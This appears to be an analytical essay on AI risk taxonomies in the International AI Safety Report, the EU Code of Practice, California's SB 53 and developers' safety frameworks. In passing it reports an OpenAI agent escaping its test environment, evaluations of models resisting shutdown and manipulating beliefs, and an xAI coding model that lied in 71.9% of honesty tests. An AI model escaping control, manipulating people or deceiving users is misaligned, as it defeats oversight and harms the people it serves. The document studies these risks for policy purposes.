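Short summaries of the Report make this mistake easier. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, written by a law firm, puts effects on jobs and autonomy under the heading "Systemic Risks" and abbreviates general-purpose AI to "GPAI". European lawyers use that abbreviation for the models the AI Act regulates, so they have good reason to read the heading in the Act's sense.

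The opposite mistake affects arguments about what the law should cover. Critics of the Code cited the 2025 edition to show that privacy and environmental harm are systemic. An industry lobbyist could now use the same reasoning against them, pointing out that the 2026 edition no longer lists privacy as systemic and concluding that the experts have changed their minds. Neither argument shows what "systemic" means in the Act.

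A reader could also look to the wrong people for a remedy. EU law makes developers responsible for systemic risks, but developers often can't do much about the ones in the Report. For example, testing a model before release won't show how many accountants will lose their jobs. Bengio and colleagues discuss unemployment insurance, retraining and better monitoring of which occupations are at risk, all of which depend mainly on governments and employers.

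*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) distinguishes systemic risk, which depends on the capabilities of the underlying model, from the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which depends on what a system is for. A tool for screening job applicants can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small and old, and a frontier model can pose a systemic risk before anyone has built a product with it. The "high-risk" label adds to the confusion because it sounds like a milder form of systemic risk.

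The Report and the Code both include loss of control, but they define it differently. In the Report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the Code, it means that people can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control as the Report defines it. A developer can't use that conclusion to dismiss the risk under the Code, because the Code's definition also covers less extreme failures. If people could still stop the OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026, the incident might count as loss of control under the Code but not under the Report.

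### Documented influence

The governments that supported the Report haven't adopted its categories. Bengio and colleagues state that the Report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of these governments, and that the experts they nominated gave only technical feedback.

The Report's best-documented influence on a regulatory text is on the second draft of the EU Code. The drafters named the interim Report among the international frameworks they used to check whether a risk was sufficiently recognised.

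The drafting record does cite the report, but there is no sign that this check created or removed an obligation. The four risks in the final Code were already in the first draft. The interim edition also covers bias, privacy and the environment, so it gave the drafters no reason to prefer cyberattacks to any of these. In March 2025 they removed discrimination from the compulsory list, although Bengio had given bias its own section two months earlier.

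Other documented uses, such as NIST's footnote and the definition of "fully open" models in the Code's third draft, had even less legal effect. The Australian government's web page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues repeats the three categories and states that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The page gives officials some vocabulary but imposes no new duties on companies.

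The EU Code has also influenced the International AI Safety Report. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the Code as a "non-binding governance instrument" and discussed its incident-reporting rules as a possible source of evidence. A later edition of the Report may therefore cover a subject partly because the Code has produced data on it.

### Possible routes into duties

Measure 2.1 of the Code could require signatories to consider the Report. They must consider information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and any initiatives the AI Office endorses, so the Report would count if the AI Office sent it to them or endorsed the project. No such endorsement is publicly known. The scientific panel is an EU body, separate from the UN's scientific panel and from the expert panel that advises the Report's chair.

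If the AI Office endorsed the report, a signatory would have to consider what Bengio and colleagues write about human autonomy, including their finding that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. The company might add the risk to its list as a possible harm to society. It would then ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and could drop it on the grounds that people grew attached to much weaker chatbots. The endorsement would slightly expand what the company had to consider, but wouldn't require a full assessment of the risk.

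The evidence in the Report could matter more than its categories, because signatories also have to gather information from outside their own model. A company assessing cyber offence might use Bengio and colleagues' finding that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. If that figure led the company to judge the risk unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards or hold back the model. The duty would still come from the Code, and the evidence would have the same effect under a different heading in the Report.

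The 2026 edition could also influence the EU's revision of the Code through Article 56, under which the drafters must take "international approaches" into account. They could cite the edition as one such approach to defend a short list of frontier risks, or cite the UN panel's work to support a longer one. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give either.

The Report can also influence policy less directly, through international summits. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the findings would inform discussions at the summit in India that February. This is evidence of what the organisers intended, but not that any government changed its rules afterwards. No known law, court ruling or enforcement decision defines a duty using the Report's three categories, although a systematic search of government documents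 might find one.

### Whether shared words are worth having

Bengio and colleagues argue that a shared understanding is useful even without recommendations, because governments with different values can make their own choices from a common scientific basis. They also point out that regular assessments let people track changes.

The section on biological weapons supports this. In May 2024, Bengio reported no strong evidence that current systems posed this risk. In January 2025, he reported that a major company had raised its own assessment of biological risk from low to medium. By February 2026, several developers had added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A minister who reads this section in each edition can see the evidence grow and decide to act before any law requires it.

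A common list of risks can also make negotiations easier. Experts from China and the EU can disagree about how likely loss of control is and still know that they are discussing the same scenario. But a shared vocabulary is less useful for international agreements if the government of the country with the leading AI companies doesn't take part. The United States nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition but isn't on the panel's list for 2026, while China is on both.

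The case against a common vocabulary is that its terms are less widely shared than they appear. Readers can't follow the evidence on bias or privacy in the 2026 edition, and "systemic risks" now covers two subjects, one of which had no section before. The Report's use of the term also conflicts with its meaning in the law that regulates the developers the Report is about. For this category, sharing a name may do more harm than good, because two officials can agree that systemic risks need urgent attention while one is thinking of unemployment and the other of cyberattacks.

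Another danger is that governments will treat describing AI risks as acting on them. A ministry can publish a summary of the Report, list the three categories and appear to have a policy on AI risk. Readers may make this easier by mistaking the Report's descriptions for recommendations. IISD used the headline *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, although the experts describe ways to manage risks without telling governments which to adopt.

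This objection is weaker than it sounds, since a government that wants to avoid regulating AI doesn't need the Report as an excuse. The confusion over "systemic" is a more practical problem, and it is easy to fix. Officials who cite the Report can name the particular risk and give its definition, without relying on its category.

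## Whether developers' practice changed

The largest AI developers were already checking whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks when the EU's drafters finished the Code in July 2025. But in spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no threshold for manipulation. All three covered it in some form a year later.

Developers make their promises in safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. A company can rewrite its framework without changing how anyone works, so a new risk category in a framework is only weak evidence of new practice.

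### The four risks before and after the Code

The table covers the four risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess. Most of the 2025 entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares five developers' frameworks with the Code's measures.

| Developer and date | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
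|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Section on deceptive alignment | None |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Two thresholds | Threshold | Thresholds for stealth and for automated AI research | One "exploratory" threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Not tracked |
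| OpenAI, May 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Covered, without tiers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Threshold | Under evaluation | Threshold for autonomous AI research | Left out |
| Anthropic's compliance framework, as described in July 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered, together with sabotage | Covered |
| Meta, July 2025 | Chemical and biological | Covered | Not named | Not named |
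| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological | Covered | Covered | Not a separate risk |

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Like the others, it did not track manipulation. The draft xAI published that month consisted largely of placeholders.

CBRN and cyber offence were in nearly every framework from the start. Loss of control also appeared, but mostly under narrower names such as "autonomy" or "AI self-improvement", which describe what a model can do rather than what might go wrong.

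The spring 2025 versions aren't a perfect baseline, because OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs after the EU's third draft had put manipulation on the compulsory list. Neither company included manipulation, so the draft alone evidently wasn't enough to make them add it.

### Manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, and rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion before releasing it. The second version, published in April 2025, no longer included persuasion as a tracked category.

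OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought manipulation back as a risk in May 2026, but in a weaker form than in 2024, when OpenAI could tell the public that a model was a medium persuasion risk. For each of the other three risks, the framework describes three tiers and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

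OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because each message in a propaganda campaign can look harmless, and only the pattern across thousands of accounts reveals the campaign. But the Code doesn't let a signatory replace risk tiers with monitoring, so OpenAI would be breaking its commitment if the full framework it gives the AI Office, like the published one, has no tiers for manipulation.

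Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, by adding a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". It told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In one such study, described in Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a control condition without AI or to a model instructed, with varying explicitness, to steer them. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again, along with behaviour.

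This testing goes beyond adding a new heading. Still, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls research on severe manipulation risks "nascent" and warns that the company may change the threshold substantially.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic declined to cover persuasion, which it described as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". Its December 2025 announcement of a separate Frontier Compliance Framework listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the same framework as covering harmful manipulation too. Either the company added the risk in between or the announcement left it out. An addition would fit the timing, since the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

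The Code best explains why OpenAI returned to covering manipulation as a risk, since OpenAI states that it wrote its new document to meet the Code's requirements and California's. The Code's influence on Google DeepMind is less certain. Google DeepMind uses the Code's exact term, "harmful manipulation", and the timing fits, but Google DeepMind (2025) credited collaborations with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice.

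New model capabilities explain the change less well. If a surprisingly persuasive model had prompted it, the company would probably have said so. Instead, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both stress how little they know about measuring the risk.

### Borrowed wording

OpenAI uses the Code's wording when it defines cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It shortened the Code's definition of manipulation, keeping the "strategic distortion of human behavior" but dropping the references to beliefs and to high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

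The phrase "operational use" appeared in OpenAI's 2023 promises to the White House, reached the Code through the G7 and the AI Act, and is now in OpenAI's definition of cyber offence.

Google DeepMind's borrowing is less obvious. It now says its framework addresses risks from "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term. It also considers a model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", the Code's three headings for sources of risk. The framework's footnote on influences lists sources including a British government paper and other companies' policies, but not the Code. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI writes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework's clearer structure makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations.

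None of this borrowing is from a synthesized taxonomy.

### What companies were already doing

Safety frameworks are older than the Code. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, companies promised governments they would publish frameworks with risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers, including Microsoft, with published policies in December 2025.

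The Code's drafters deliberately built on developers' existing practice, so its requirements for CBRN and cyber offence mostly matched what the leading developers had already promised. Anthropic likewise describes much of its compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* marks which of its passages derive from the Code, which from California's law and which from neither. The passages derived from the Code cover the four risks, tiers beyond a developer's current models, and estimates of when the developer will reach those tiers. These estimates seem to be the hardest part to find in practice. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's public framework has a heading for them in its contents list.

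Companies also learned from each other. Meta had selected risks that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. OpenAI's April 2025 criteria were similar and reportedly based partly on Meta's. Risks that already exist without AI, or that build up slowly, fit such criteria poorly, which helps to explain why no company put discrimination in its framework. The EU's drafters reached much the same result by applying the AI Act's condition that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities.

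New capabilities better explain developers' attention to cyberattacks. In early 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. That February, OpenAI classified a model as "high" for cybersecurity for the first time. Any careful developer would have tested more for this risk after that, even without the Code.

Yet Anthropic didn't set a threshold for cyber offence in its voluntary policy. According to its July 2026 summary, that policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses cyber offence and manipulation under the compliance framework instead, and studies cybersecurity separately. The regulators' list therefore seems to have changed what Anthropic does for regulators more than its view of which thresholds matter most.

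### Two state laws with short lists

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" has two parts, and a risk must meet both.

The first is scale. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is the kind of conduct involved:

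- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't list manipulation, so it would exclude a model that swung a national election by manipulating voters. Under the Code, the same model would be a central case of harmful manipulation.

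Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage these risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and doubts that this deters companies worth hundreds of billions.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An early version used the term "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU Code set deadlines by severity. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so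 it can explain little of what companies had changed by mid-2026, except where they were preparing early.

SB 53 is a better candidate, especially for loss of control. OpenAI's definition of that risk includes conduct that "would constitute a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft", wording that comes from California rather than the EU. Meta is an even clearer case because it never signed the Code. In July 2025 its framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but by June 2026 it had added provisions on loss of control. The Code's commitments can't have required this, though Meta may also have had its duties under Article 55 in mind.

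The removal test gives a different result for California than for the EU. Deleting "evading the control of its developer or user" from SB 53 would change large developers' legal duty, because they could then drop much of what they publish on loss of control without breaking the law. SB 53 has no general clause about harm to "society as a whole" that would still require them to publish it.

A short list of risks can create duties without a broad taxonomy behind it. California's legislators needed only a few named dangers and a casualty figure, not 24 subdomains. The duty they created covers very little, so a company could publish an excellent framework under SB 53 without mentioning bias, privacy or manipulation.

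Longer lists of risks can still enter developers' frameworks through one provision of SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't specify which risks to take from those standards. OpenAI names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the standards that inform its approach.

### What OpenAI's earlier framework guaranteed

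*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) used the MIT AI Risk Repository to measure how much the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework leaves out. Alexander Saeri also co-authored the Repository.

Coggins and colleagues first listed the risks that OpenAI had prioritised for evaluation and matched them to the Repository's 24 subdomains. OpenAI's three tracked categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) corresponded to parts of three subdomains. Three more subdomains were subjects for research but not systematic evaluation. OpenAI was free to evaluate the risks in the remaining 18 but had not prioritised them. Coggins and colleagues therefore write that OpenAI's framework "deprioritises" 21 of the 24 subdomains.

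For the second step they used a method from the study of technology for describing what an object allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving. They applied these terms to the framework's provisions for OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee.

Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI requested some evaluations but did not require any. The chief executive could act without the advisory group or reject its recommendations. The board could reverse a decision, but the chief executive sat on the committee responsible for oversight. OpenAI had also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which Coggins and colleagues read as encouragement to release medium-risk models without extra safeguards.

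The finding about demands is more useful than the count of subdomains. In the Repository, cyberattacks and weapons share one subdomain, while socioeconomic and environmental harms have six. By a rough mapping, a framework that covered all four of the Code's specified risks would still omit about 20 subdomains. A low count therefore shows that a framework is narrow, but not that it misses the most dangerous risks. The count also understates OpenAI's testing, because the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and other problems that its framework didn't prioritise.

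The standard for "demand" is also strict. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that would be true of almost any company policy. A regulator can turn a request into something closer to a demand, but SB 53 had not taken effect when Coggins and colleagues were finishing their analysis in September 2025.

California's law has since made a difference, but not to the older document the study examined, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that satisfies the law. It calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The duty to follow a published framework may not cover promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

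Anthropic has split its promises in the same way. Gallagher calls its compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and objects that the framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic answers that the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Because the more detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, the company is free to change them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

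Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. The researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI tentatively welcomes this and thinks the other two companies did not need separate documents.

### Assessments in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a public assessment of compliance. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They didn't audit the companies against the Code, and each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation.

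The index gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Mistral received an F and a recommendation to publish a full framework. Mistral signed the whole Code but scored lower than Meta, which refused to sign any of it, so a signature is a poor guide to the quality of what a company publishes. Mistral may have given the AI Office a better document than the public has seen.

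The experts mainly complained that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Companies had expanded them as American and European deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

That retreat doesn't necessarily violate the Code, because each company defines acceptable risk for itself. Google DeepMind, for example, has a marginal-risk clause, on the reasoning that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available.

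Other evidence concerns whether companies follow the frameworks they have. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks this, and Gallagher describes three of its cases:

- In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
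- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity, without all the safeguards against misalignment that its framework appeared to require. It called its own wording ambiguous.
- The same month, Google released a much more capable version of its Deep Think system and at first pointed to evaluations of an older model. It later said that it had carried out additional ones.

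These are a critic's accounts of three disputed cases, all from before the AI Office could enforce anything, and they concern the companies' own rules rather than the Code's. But the xAI case is hard to dismiss, because the company had set a numerical threshold a week earlier, and a model that writes and runs code has more opportunity to do damage by deceiving its users than one that only chats.

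### What the public documents leave out

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains under the Code. The Code requires companies to publish no more than a summary, and only where necessary, so forecasts, detailed thresholds and the reasons for accepting a risk may be in documents that only the AI Office sees.

OpenAI may have unpublished tiers for manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework lists manipulation but doesn't show how thoroughly the company tested for it or whether a result ever delayed a release. The AI Office can check both points, but so far it has published no findings on how any signatory handles the four risks.
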